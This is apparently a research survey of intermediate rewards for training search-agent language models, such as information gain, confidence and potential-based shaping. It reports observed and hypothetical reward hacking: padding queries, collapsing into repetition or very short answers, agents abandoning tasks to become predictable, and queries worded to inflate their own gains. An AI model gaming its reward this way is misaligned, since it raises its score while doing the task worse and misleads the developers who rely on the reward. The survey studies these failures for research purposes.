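In InfoReasoner's example about *The Hitman's Bodyguard*, the search earned a reward of +0.808, although the model then answered Gary Oldman instead of Samuel L. Jackson. The passages printed in the paper name four actors and the hitman's character, but not who played him. They narrowed the choice, and the model may have guessed among the names, though Hu and colleagues present the example as a successful search followed by a reasoning error. The gain shows that the passages made "Samuel L. Jackson" more likely, not that they answered the question.

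Liang and colleagues have a clearer example. A model was asked who directed the film that won Best Picture in 1994. Its first search, which had a gain of 1.58, found a page stating that Robert Zemeckis directed *Forrest Gump*, the winner among films of that year. A second search returned the film's producer, and the model gave her name as its answer. The first search still deserves credit because it found the director, even though the model's answer was wrong.

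This example also shows how much the gain depends on the reference answer. *Schindler's List*, directed by Steven Spielberg, won the award at the ceremony held in 1994. In another attempt, the model answered "Steven Spielberg" after two vague searches, and the program marked it wrong. A search that led to *Schindler's List* would probably have received a low or negative score, even though it would have answered the question under a natural reading.

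Correct final answers are an imperfect measure of a search's usefulness too. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, and in others the model already knew the answer. Sometimes the documents supplied one missing fact and the model knew the rest, so the search helped even though the documents were not enough on their own.

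### Documents that work only together

On the *Love Bites* question, two documents together raised the model's confidence by more than the sum of their separate gains, which shows why it can be impossible to give each search a single correct value. Hu and colleagues report this effect for only one question, but it should be common when each document supplies one step of the reasoning.

Suppose the log-probability of "Bolton" is −3.0 with the question alone, −2.8 with only the first document, −1.8 with only the second and −0.3 with both. The separate gains are 0.2 and 1.2, and the joint gain is 2.7. There are several reasonable ways to divide the credit between the documents.

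| How the gain is calculated | First search | Second search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each document to the question alone | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Add the documents in the order the model found them | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| Remove each document while keeping the other | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Average over both possible orders | 0.85 | 1.85 | 2.70 |

The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It gives the right total and does not depend on the order, but it requires the probability of the answer for every subset of the documents, which means 32 contexts for five searches.

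Even the Shapley value includes a case where the model has the second document without the first. In the actual run, the model needed the band's name to write the second query. If the first search had failed, the model would probably have lost the whole gain of 2.7. Deleting a document from the text can therefore give a very different value from preventing the search that found it.

When two pages contain the same fact, the problem is reversed. If the program tests each page alone, both get the full gain. If it adds them in order, the first gets nearly all of it. If it removes one at a time and keeps the other, neither gets much.

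Hu and colleagues say that the result supports their reward because the reward favours searches that gather complementary evidence. But their training algorithm calculates gains as in the first row of the table, so it leaves out the extra gain from combining documents.

### Larger gains in successful runs

If gains in confidence measure how useful a search was, runs with larger gains should end in correct answers more often. Dou (2026) tested this in *CIGPO* with a three-billion-parameter model that answered HotpotQA questions by choosing which passages to read from a fixed set. Dou used a frozen reference model to measure how much each passage raised the log-probability of the known answer, then added up the gains in each run.

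| Outcome | Runs | Average total gain | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Invalid format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Correct runs had almost twice the gain of wrong ones. They also took slightly more turns, but this explains little of the difference, because the average gain divided by the average number of turns is still about 2.7 for correct runs and 1.6 for wrong ones.

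Dou warns that the correct runs may have had easier questions. For example, a question whose answer appears word for word in one passage would tend to produce both a large gain and a correct answer with any model. The table also combines runs from four stages of training. The model answered more questions correctly in the later stages, and if it also chose passages with larger gains then, gains and correct answers would be correlated even if the gains had no effect on the answers. Comparing several runs on the same question at the same stage would remove both problems.

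The wrong runs still had an average gain of 2.10, so a positive gain does not reliably indicate that the model will answer correctly. The invalid runs had a larger gain than the wrong ones, probably because in some of them the model found good evidence but failed to produce a properly formatted answer.

Liang and colleagues likewise report that, throughout training, searches in correct runs had larger gains than searches in incorrect runs. This too could be because some questions are easier than others.

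### What to compare the search with

Every gain is a difference in the model's confidence between two contexts, so it includes the effect of anything that differs between them. The simplest comparison is with an empty context, which leaves out the documents. But removing them also shortens the text and changes its layout, and both can affect the model's probabilities. If adding documents raised the log-probability of the answer by 0.6 whatever they said, a useless search would be credited with a gain of 0.6 and pass IG-Search's filter.

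InfoReasoner also changes the instructions, telling the model to answer from its own knowledge before the search and from the given document afterwards. In the *Instinct* example, the model may have been able to identify *Instinct* as a magazine from its own knowledge but followed the instruction to rely on documents about a song. The reward of −0.915 therefore combines the effects of the documents and the new instruction.

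When a method compares the model's confidence after each turn with its confidence after the one before, as IGPO does, the change includes the effect of the model's own reasoning. An example from Liang and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. The model was looking for the name of Wilhelm Wundt's father, and its first search had already found a page that gave it as Maximilian. The average log-probability per answer token was −2.07 after that search and −0.41 after a second search for the father, a rise of 1.66. When the program replaced the second search's documents and summary with unrelated ones, the log-probability still rose to −1.15, so more than half of the rise did not depend on what the second search found. That part may have come from the model's writing that it needed to find Wundt's father, which drew attention to the name already on the first page.

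Liang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with four different comparison contexts.

| What replaces the search result | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random documents and their summary | 43.0% |
| Random documents, with the model's own summary kept | 42.8% |
| The lowest-ranked documents for the same query | 41.4% |
| Nothing | 40.3% |
| No information-gain reward | 40.3% |

With an empty context, the reward worked no better than no reward. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length, and report that most of the loss was on multi-hop questions, where the resulting bias could build up over several searches. They think the lowest-ranked documents did worse than random ones because still sharing some of the query's topic weakened the contrast.

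The first two results are harder to explain because their accuracy was almost the same. If the model's own summary contains the answer, keeping it should make the correct answer probable in both contexts and leave a much smaller gain. Perhaps the training works with quite different measures of a search's value, as long as they rank the queries in roughly the same order. The experiment is good evidence about which comparison trains a better model, but only indirect evidence about which one measures usefulness.

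Comparing a search with random documents can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant passages can make a model do worse on questions it could answer from memory, so a search that returned harmless but useless pages could look helpful next to random ones. The best comparison depends on the decision the reward is meant to train. Random documents are suitable for judging whether a query was well written, because the model would have read something in either case. To judge whether the model should have searched at all, the comparison should be with a run in which it continues without searching.

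### Testing whether the gain measures usefulness

A valid test would need a measure of usefulness that does not come from the same probabilities as the reward. One option is to stop a run just before a search and have the same model continue from that point many times, half with the search and half without it. The difference between the two halves in the share of correct final answers is the effect of the search. Researchers could then check whether searches that raised confidence more also had larger effects. A third set of continuations, with unrelated documents of the same length, would separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of having more text.

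All the continuations of a run would be about the same question, so the question's difficulty could not explain the difference between them. To cover the four cases in the first table, the researchers would need some questions that the model can answer from memory and some for which the search tool returns false or irrelevant pages. For questions that need several searches, they would also have to block combinations of searches, since blocking one at a time would miss the joint effects.

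Reliably detecting that one search raised accuracy from 50% to 60% takes about 390 continuations with the search and 390 without it. That is far too many to run for every search in training, so developers use the change in probability instead, which takes less computation. They could still run this test on a few hundred searches, or on several thousand with fewer continuations for each. Hu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Dou all show that final accuracy can be higher when their rewards are used, but none reports a test of this kind.

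## What models learn when trained on their own confidence

The tests of usefulness above hold the model fixed. Training changes the model, making it more likely to repeat whatever raised its reward, whether or not its searches improved. Researchers have observed some of the resulting failures in training runs and proved that others follow from the form of the reward. A third group is possible because the reward would reinforce those behaviours, but the experiments described here do not show a search agent doing them.

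### Fewer searches and longer queries

Liang and colleagues observed two failures while developing IG-Search, which gives each query a bonus if the documents it finds make the known answer more probable than random documents do. The first came from negative bonuses. Throughout training, about 27% of searches had a gain below −0.5, meaning the real documents did clearly worse than random ones. Applying these penalties at full strength made the model search less. For about 30 steps it searched as often as a model trained with the standard settings, but then its average fell steadily towards 1.0 search per question, while the standard model settled at about 1.85. The fully penalized model's accuracy was 39.1%, lower than the 40.3% reached with no information-gain reward.

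The curve in Liang and colleagues' paper falls only to about one search per question, though they describe this as a collapse into never searching. The model may have stopped there because, at the start of training, the average gain was about 0.45 for the first search in a run and close to zero for the second. Stopping after one search kept most of the bonus and avoided most of the penalties, but the model also lost the ability to answer questions that need two searches, such as the one about *Love Bites*.

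The second failure was reward hacking in the strict sense, and it appeared when the program did not divide the bonus by the length of the query. If each token receives a full bonus of 0.516, a six-token query receives 3.1 in total, while a 20-token query receives 10.3 for finding the same page. With this reward, the model learned to write abnormally long queries that retrieved worse documents, and its accuracy was 40.8%.

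The final method has four safeguards. The last column gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model trained without that row's safeguard. With all four, the model's accuracy is 43.0%.

| Safeguard | What the program does | What it should prevent | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Sets gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero | Bonuses and penalties on questions the model can already answer | 41.6% |
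| Smaller penalties | Multiplies negative gains by 0.1 | Avoiding searches | 39.1% |
| Soft cap | Replaces a gain g above 3 with 3 + log(g − 2) | A few very large gains dominating an update | 42.0% |
| Length division | Divides the bonus by the number of query tokens | Padding queries | 40.8% |

The soft cap reduces a gain of 10 to 5.1, so a better search still earns more, but not in proportion. It affected 15% of searches at step 50 and 20% at step 200. Removing it lowered accuracy by only one point. Some of that drop could be chance, since the full method's average had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across training runs. The drops from full-strength penalties and undivided bonuses are too large to be chance.

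Shrinking the penalties creates an incentive that a model could exploit by running many unreliable searches to collect bonuses. Suppose a careless query has a gain of +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its average gain is zero, but multiplying the negative value by 0.1 raises the average to +0.45. There is some evidence that the trained model didn't exploit this, because on single-fact questions it searched less than a model trained without the bonus. Removing the penalties altogether would strengthen the incentive, and Liang and colleagues found that this gave lower accuracy than keeping a tenth of each penalty.

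### When the confidence reward outweighs the task

ΔBelief-RL, which trains agents to play Twenty Questions, adds a reward for each reply that raises the probability of the secret word. Auzina and colleagues varied the weight on this reward. Training was stable at 0.05, worked best at 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or more. (A caption in the paper describes the same runs more mildly, as converging to a worse result.)

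The collapse makes sense given the size of the rewards. The change in log-probability after one reply ranged from about −22 to 24, while winning the game was worth 2. The largest rise earns 2.4 with a weight of 0.1, slightly more than a win, but 12 with a weight of 0.5, as much as six wins. At the higher weight, a single surprising reply can therefore affect the total reward more than finding the word does.

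Auzina and colleagues tried several ways of controlling these extremes. When they left the changes as they were, or measured them with a lagged copy of the model, large and often negative values outweighed the result of the game. Passing the changes through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1, removed too much information, because a change of 3 becomes 0.995 and a change of 20 becomes 1.000. Setting negative changes to zero worked best. The collapse at high weights is good evidence that training became unstable, but not that the agents had found a trick for raising their reward.

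### Training on confidence alone

Both of these methods use the known answer. Researchers have also trained models to reason, without a search tool, on rewards that need no answers at all. Intuitor, a method from 2025, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from treating every token as equally likely. For a response y of |y| tokens to a question x, the reward is

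self-certainty = (1/|y|) Σ KL(U ‖ p(· | x, earlier tokens)),

where U gives the same probability to every token in the vocabulary, p is the model's distribution for the next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a self-certainty of 0.07, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 give 0.95. It makes no difference which token has the 0.9.

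In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) examined Intuitor's reward and several related rewards. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems.) They conclude that all the rewards they examined sharpen the model's initial distribution, making the answers it already favours more probable and the others less so.

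Their main proof concerns majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and every response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Training balances this reward against a penalty for moving away from the current policy, and β is the weight of the penalty. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy for one round of training raises it to

p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

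Each complete round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.5, the answer's probability rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 over three complete rounds. The model therefore learns to answer the *Love Bites* question reliably if the majority answer is Bolton, but becomes almost certain of a wrong answer if it is Manchester.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes it more probable. The second assumption comes close to assuming the result. A real update also moves the probability only part of the way to p_new, and a probability that always rises could still level off below 1 if the steps became small enough. The proof is best read as explaining which way training moves the probability, and the experiments show how far.

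In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as a reward for correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues adjusted four training settings for each of five rewards, and the model eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

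The five rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole response | Answers became too short |
| Entropy, averaged over the tokens | The model repeated itself |
| Log-probability, averaged over the tokens | The model repeated itself |

The last three failures are the same kind of reward hacking as IG-Search's long queries. Multiplying token probabilities favours short responses because each extra token lowers the product. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but favours padding with repeated phrases, because a phrase the model has just written is very easy to predict.

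To see whether training corrected errors or only strengthened existing preferences, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using the averaged log-probability as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its original answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it.

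Collapse depended heavily on the number of training problems. After 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems were stable, while those trained on 512 or more had begun to gain reward at the expense of accuracy. Across three repetitions, training on 32 problems never collapsed and training on 512 always did. Even with 32 problems chosen so that almost all the majority answers were wrong, the model improved on separate test problems. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. The model trained on 32 problems did move about half as far from its starting distribution as the one trained on 512. On this account, it memorised a few wrong answers without losing its general ability to reason, and favouring its most likely answer more strongly helped on other problems where that answer was right.

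The time to collapse also depended on the starting model. With settings that speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with known answers, so He and colleagues propose using this time as a test, one that takes little compute, of how well a model's confidence tracks correctness.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about search agents. A search brings in text from outside the model, so the model's initial knowledge does not limit it in the same way. An entropy reward for searching also rewards a drop in uncertainty rather than a low final level. But the model still has to interpret what it finds, and an entropy reward would strengthen the habits it already has. If it usually adopts the first plausible name on a page, training could make it do so more consistently, which would help on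 questions where the first name tends to be right and hurt on others.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

There is a way to add rewards for intermediate steps that provably does not change which policy is best. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, which for a search agent is the text so far. In a task without discounting, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the extra reward for a step is

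Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before the step).

The intermediate terms cancel over a whole run, as they do when successive falls in entropy are added up. If the potential at the end of a run is always zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent did. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

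Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, applied this to search agents. Their potential is the log of the total probability that a teacher model gives to the accepted answers. The teacher is a frozen copy of the policy, which the program replaces with a newer copy every 200 updates or so. In the *Love Bites* example, with the same invented log-probabilities for "Bolton" as before, the rewards would be as follows. (The real method multiplies them all by a constant weight.)

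| Turn | Potential before | Potential after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the band | −2.5 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| Search for its home town | −2.3 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Final answer | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Whole run | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

A run that answers without searching goes straight from −2.5 to 0 and also receives 2.5. The model therefore cannot raise its total by searching more, splitting a query in two or padding its text. IGPO gives turn rewards only for the rises before the answer, which leaves out the final 0.1. Its raw total is 2.4 for the run that searches and zero for a run that doesn't, so this guarantee does not apply to IGPO.

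The guarantee also limits what a model can learn from the shaped reward. If an outcome reward favours a search that adds very little accuracy, the shaped reward does too. Xie, Thomas and colleagues train with PPO, which subtracts an estimate of the expected future reward from the reward the model received. Under their settings, a perfect estimate would cancel the shaping completely. Shaping can therefore help only by making an imperfect estimate easier to learn or by making training more stable.

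A seven-billion-parameter model trained with TIPS matched the reference answer on 41.7% of questions, compared with 37.3% when trained with PPO and an outcome reward alone. The proof covers any fixed teacher, but it concerns the best possible policy and does not guarantee that training will get closer to it. When Xie, Thomas and colleagues used a Llama model as the teacher for the same policy, accuracy fell to 29.0%. A better-matched teacher that had itself learned to search with TIPS gave only 30.0%. The weight on the shaping also mattered. Compared with PPO alone, a four-billion-parameter model did 7.3% better when the average reward per turn was between 0.05 and 0.3, but 3.4% worse when it was between 0.3 and 1.0.

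### Clipping, averaging and normalising

Developers often adjust step rewards to keep training stable, but several common adjustments break the cancellation that the guarantee depends on. For example, if a model's belief in the correct answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.2, the rewards for those two changes should cancel, but these adjustments can leave a nonzero total.

| Rule for negative changes | First step | Second step | Total |
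|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | −0.69 | +0.69 | 0 |
| Multiply them by 0.1 | −0.07 | +0.69 | 0.62 |
| Set them to zero | 0 | +0.69 | 0.69 |

Clipping at zero rewards this loop, but whether a model would learn it depends on the rest of the reward. ΔBelief-RL, which clips in this way, subtracts 0.05 for each turn, so two extra turns lose 0.10. With a weight of 0.1, the loop increases the total reward only if the belief falls and recovers by a factor of more than 2.7. With a weight of 0.5, a factor of 1.22 is enough. These figures use raw rewards, before the program standardises them within each group of attempts. The trained agents' shorter games suggest that they did not learn the loop. Auzina and colleagues also found that the per-turn penalty stabilised training more than any other part of the reward.

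Dropping negative changes worked best for ΔBelief-RL, but a similar variant of TIPS matched only 35.2% of reference answers, compared with 40.9% for the unclipped reward in the same test and 37.3% with no shaping. Xie, Thomas and colleagues think the variant lost useful information about harmful searches. PPO's estimate of future reward may also handle large negative values better than the comparison between attempts that ΔBelief-RL uses.

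InfoReasoner introduces a different distortion by averaging the gains of all the searches in a run. If a first search has a gain of 2.0 and a second has a gain of 1.0, the average falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and with the method's weight of 0.6 the second search lowers the reward by 0.3. The second search is still worth making if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, which adds 1. If another search probably wouldn't change whether the answer is right, the reward favours stopping after the best search. This too follows from the formula, but the experiments on InfoReasoner do not isolate its effect on training.

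The clearest observed failure comes from normalising. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household and shopping tasks. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The reward was 0.1 times the change in that score, so it could add or subtract at most 0.1 over a whole run, while completing a household task earned 10. The formal guarantee does not apply, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions, but a reward this small looks harmless.

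GRPO magnified this reward, as it does a small search bonus. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail, and their totals from the prediction reward are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as those for success and failure in a mixed group. If the developers cut the reward to a tenth, the standard deviation also falls to a tenth and the advantages stay the same. Wang proves that the reward's weight cancels whenever the prediction reward causes most of the variation within a failed group.

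All eleven runs with this reward and the standard form of GRPO collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents' predictions became almost perfectly accurate while their success rate fell to around zero. Wang compares this to the dark room problem, an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise would not stay in a dark room. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all produced advantages between 7 and 9 and a final success rate of at most 1%. The advantages could grow this large because the program standardised up to about 200 steps together. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those trained without the prediction reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed only partly fixed the problem.

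Search agents trained with an answer-likelihood reward are less prone to this failure, because they cannot make a known answer more probable just by finding somewhere predictable. The problem of scale still applies. In IG-Search's training, every attempt failed on 58% of questions at the first step and on 10% at step 200. In such cases, InfoReasoner can turn a small difference in gain into a full-sized advantage, while IG-Search's bonus keeps its intended size. InfoReasoner can also inflate small differences this way when every attempt succeeds.

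### Making the gain easier to earn

A model could increase a gain by assigning the correct answer a lower probability before the search. Whether training encourages this depends on what the comparison context contains.

InfoReasoner uses the question alone as its comparison context. All attempts in a group share that question, so their starting probabilities are the same apart from sampling noise, and no attempt can get a higher reward by lowering its starting probability. IGPO compares each turn with the one before. A model could lower the probability in one turn and raise it in the next, but the raw loss and gain cancel over the run.

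IG-Search leaves more room for a model to raise its reward without searching better, because both of its contexts include the model's query and the bonus goes to the query's tokens. Suppose the model searches for "Buzzcocks formed in Manchester" instead of "Buzzcocks formed in". Mentioning Manchester might lower the log-probability of the correct answer, "Bolton", from −3.0 to −4.0 when random documents follow, but leave it at −0.3 when the right page follows. The gain then rises from 2.7 to 3.7, although both queries find the same page. A frozen reference model would not prevent this, because its input would include the same misleading query.

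This failure is possible, but the training records of Liang and colleagues suggest that better searching explains at least part of the rise in gains. The average gain rose from about 0.15 to 0.61 during training, and the model's searches also returned documents containing the known answer more often than those of models trained without the bonus. Wording queries to make the comparison worse could not make searches find the answer more often. A direct test would track the two log-probabilities separately and check whether the one with random documents falls during training.

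A model might also learn to prefer sources that never express doubt. Suppose historians disagree about the date of a battle, and one page explains the dispute while another states a single date without comment. An entropy reward is higher for the second page, so the model could learn this preference over many questions. It has little chance to do so when training on a stored copy of Wikipedia, but the live web would offer many pages like the second.

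The choice of questions creates a similar risk. Developers normally choose the training questions, but some systems have one model write problems for another to solve. If the first model were rewarded for how much the solver's entropy fell after searching, it could ask for the fourth word on an obscure web page. Searching would take the solver from very uncertain to certain, but the solver would learn nothing useful. The closest observed case is Wang's agents, which gave up their tasks to become predictable, though they had no search tool.

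### The alarm and the display

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves which rewards favour informative choices in a small invented environment. A machine has a display and an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off. Play keeps the display on, and it shows random digits and colours when the agent presses buttons. The agent already knows the odds of every digit and colour, so it learns nothing from the display. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

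Inspection is the better way to explore because an agent that has inspected knows the odds, so it could simulate the display's output by flipping coins. If the agent plays instead, it cannot work out the answer inspection would have given, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later.

Viteri and colleagues worked out which mode an agent would choose if it maximised each reward perfectly.

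| Reward | What it pays for | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Observations the agent has rarely seen | Play, over 64 or more steps |
| Surprise | Observations the agent thought improbable | Play |
| Empowerment | Influence over a later observation | Play |
| Information gain | Falls in entropy over the possible worlds | Inspect |
| Brier gain | Increases in the concentration of belief, measured by squared probabilities | Inspect |
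| Absolute and Hellinger change | The size of each change in belief | Inspect |

The results for surprise, empowerment and all the belief-based rewards hold when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If later rewards count just as much and the agent can wait forever, information gain and Brier gain no longer distinguish the two modes. An agent that listens for long enough becomes almost sure whether the alarm will ring, so every policy earns the same total of two bits (1.39 nats). A search agent has a limited number of turns, and over any finite number of steps both rewards favour inspection.

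Rewarding the size of each change in belief passes the alarm test but fails another test, in which the agent has to learn four unknown bits. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there are sixteen possible worlds. The agent can either see all four bits at once or see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. The totals below follow from the definitions of the rewards.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
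|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in nats | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger change | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Absolute change adds up how far the probability of each possible world moved. Four unknown bits give sixteen worlds, which start out equally likely. Learning one bit halves the number of possible worlds and always earns 1, so learning three bits separately earns 3. Learning all four at once earns only 1.88. A search agent with this reward would prefer three pages that each settled part of a question to one page that settled all of it. Information gain and Brier gain avoid this problem because their expected total depends only on the beliefs at the start and the end, much as in potential-based shaping.

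Viteri and colleagues prove a general version of this for a finite number of possible worlds. If the agent initially gives each world some probability, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher total undiscounted expected information gain. The theorem supports an entropy reward, but only for an agent whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule and whose possible worlds include the real one. It is also about policies that maximise the reward perfectly, and does not predict what a model will learn in a few hundred steps of GRPO.

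## How the signals compare in accuracy and cost

A proof about ideal agents cannot show which signal trains a better search agent in practice. The most direct evidence would come from training the same model on the same questions with each of the four signals separately, but no published experiment appears to do this. A study from May 2026 compares an answer-likelihood reward with an outcome reward under matched conditions, and a study from October 2026 compares retrieval labels with an outcome reward in the same way. Neither includes an entropy reward or a test of whether the model needed to search.

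### An answer-likelihood reward against an outcome reward

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods, all retrained in the same codebase on 9,000 multi-hop questions with eight attempts per question. Search-R1 rewards only exact matches with the known answer. IGPO also rewards each turn that makes the known answer more probable. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO work out the credit for each step from the final answers alone. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations, while Tree-GRPO restarts attempts from intermediate points and compares the branches.

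The models could search a copy of Wikipedia up to four times. They wrote their searches either as structured tool calls, which Qwen's chat models had already learned, or between simple tags. The table gives the share of exact matches on 4,125 test questions.

| Model and search format | Search-R1 | IGPO | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tool calls | 49.5% | 49.1% | 47.2% | 44.6% |
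| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tool calls | 45.2% | 33.8% | 44.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.5% | 29.7% | 43.5% | 40.5% |

Search-R1 came first in three of the five settings and IGPO in none. IGPO beat Search-R1 once, by half a point, and lost by 11 and 16 points in two other settings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model follows instructions too poorly for its probability of the known answer to reflect what a search found. This is plausible for the base model, but it does not explain the 11-point loss with a model tuned to follow instructions.

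Wang and colleagues' original IGPO experiments gave a very different result. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IGPO scored 8.3 F1 points higher than ordinary GRPO. They used live Google results, larger groups of attempts and longer runs, all of which might favour a reward for each turn. The reimplementation may also have put IGPO at a disadvantage, because it trained IGPO on F1 scores and Search-R1 on exact matches, then compared them on exact matches.

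Zhao and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. They sampled four answers to each test question, which reduces chance variation in answering but not in training. They also adjusted the learning rate for each method to prevent collapse.

The ranking depended on settings unrelated to the reward. When the researchers doubled the batch size from 32 to 64 questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags, Search-R1 rose from 39.6% to 44.9%, moving from third place to first, and Tree-GRPO fell from 41.3% to 38.3%, moving from first to last.

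Missing documents had a large effect too. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these studies use lacked evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once during training. Of those 1,697, it answered 831 correctly on every attempt and 866 on only some attempts. On the 866, the model learned from differences between attempts that probably came more from memory and guessing than from searching.

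The results in the table use the completed document collection. Adding the missing documents before training raised accuracy by 2.1 to 5.8 points, depending on the method. These gains are as large as many that papers credit to a new reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the collection matters more than the training algorithm, which is too strong given the 16-point gap in the last row.

They also retrained the methods on only the 5,679 questions that both copies of Wikipedia could answer. IGPO then scored highest with both copies, at 46.8% and 47.9%, compared with 45.8% and 46.1% for Search-R1. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which copy, but IGPO leads either way.) Every question in the main comparison already had its documents, so unanswerable questions cannot have obscured IGPO's advantage there. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

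On 2,000 further questions, IGPO was the most accurate method, at 66.1% compared with 64.0% for Search-R1, but it averaged 3.0 searches per question and Search-R1 averaged 2.0. About 40% of the documents IGPO retrieved had already appeared in earlier searches, compared with 4% for Search-R1. Zhao and colleagues think IGPO's turn rewards encourage too much searching. However, when they trained the same model with a batch size of 64, it averaged only 1.5 searches on the main test questions, and the base model searched exactly once per question. The extra searching may therefore be specific to one training run.

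### Retrieval labels against an outcome reward

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14,000 questions. They built the questions from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of linked facts, and labelled each one with its sub-questions and the passages that answer them. A program could then check how much of the required evidence each search had found. As in StepSearch, these labels specify what to find but not whether to search.

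The researchers compared three signals:

- Coverage is the share of sub-questions for which the model has found all the supporting passages.
- Ordered coverage counts a sub-question only after the model has found the evidence for the sub-questions it depends on.
- Answer match checks whether any retrieved document contains the known answer. It needs answer labels but no retrieval labels.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The model's first search found passages about the monarch and the dynasty, but not the one naming his father, so coverage is two-thirds. Ordered coverage is only one-third, because the dynasty doesn't count until the model has identified the father.

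The researchers either added each signal to the reward for the whole run or credited it to the query that found the new evidence. The outcome reward was always the F1 score of the final answer. With that reward alone, the model averaged an F1 score of 51.3 on 3,197 questions from seven sets.

| Signal | Added to the run's reward | Credited to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Ordered coverage | 52.8 | 53.0 |
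| Answer match | 52.7 | 53.5 |

All six versions did better than the outcome reward alone. The best, coverage credited to the query, raised the score from 46.3 to 51.1 on multi-hop questions and from 56.7 to 57.9 on single-fact questions.

Answer match achieved almost three-quarters of the best gain without any retrieval labels. The remaining 0.8-point gap is weak evidence that such labels are worth paying for, since Huang, Hou and colleagues report no repeated runs and used the same benchmarks to guide development.

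Answer match is also a useful baseline for answer-likelihood rewards. It uses the same known answers but needs only a text comparison, so a reward based on probabilities should outperform it to justify the extra computation. IG-Search outperformed a similar baseline, which already rewarded summaries that contained the known answer.

The benefit depended on crediting the right search. Shuffling the credits among attempts at the same question lowered the score for coverage from 54.3 to 52.2. The score for answer match fell from 53.5 to 50.4, below the score for the outcome reward alone.

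They also tested whether step rewards help mainly by breaking ties between attempts with the same outcome, which is one of the main arguments for IGPO. The score was 52.1 when they limited the coverage credit to tied groups and 54.0 when they limited it to groups with different outcomes. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups in which the outcome reward already distinguished between attempts, though the comparison is approximate because the two restrictions removed different amounts of credit.

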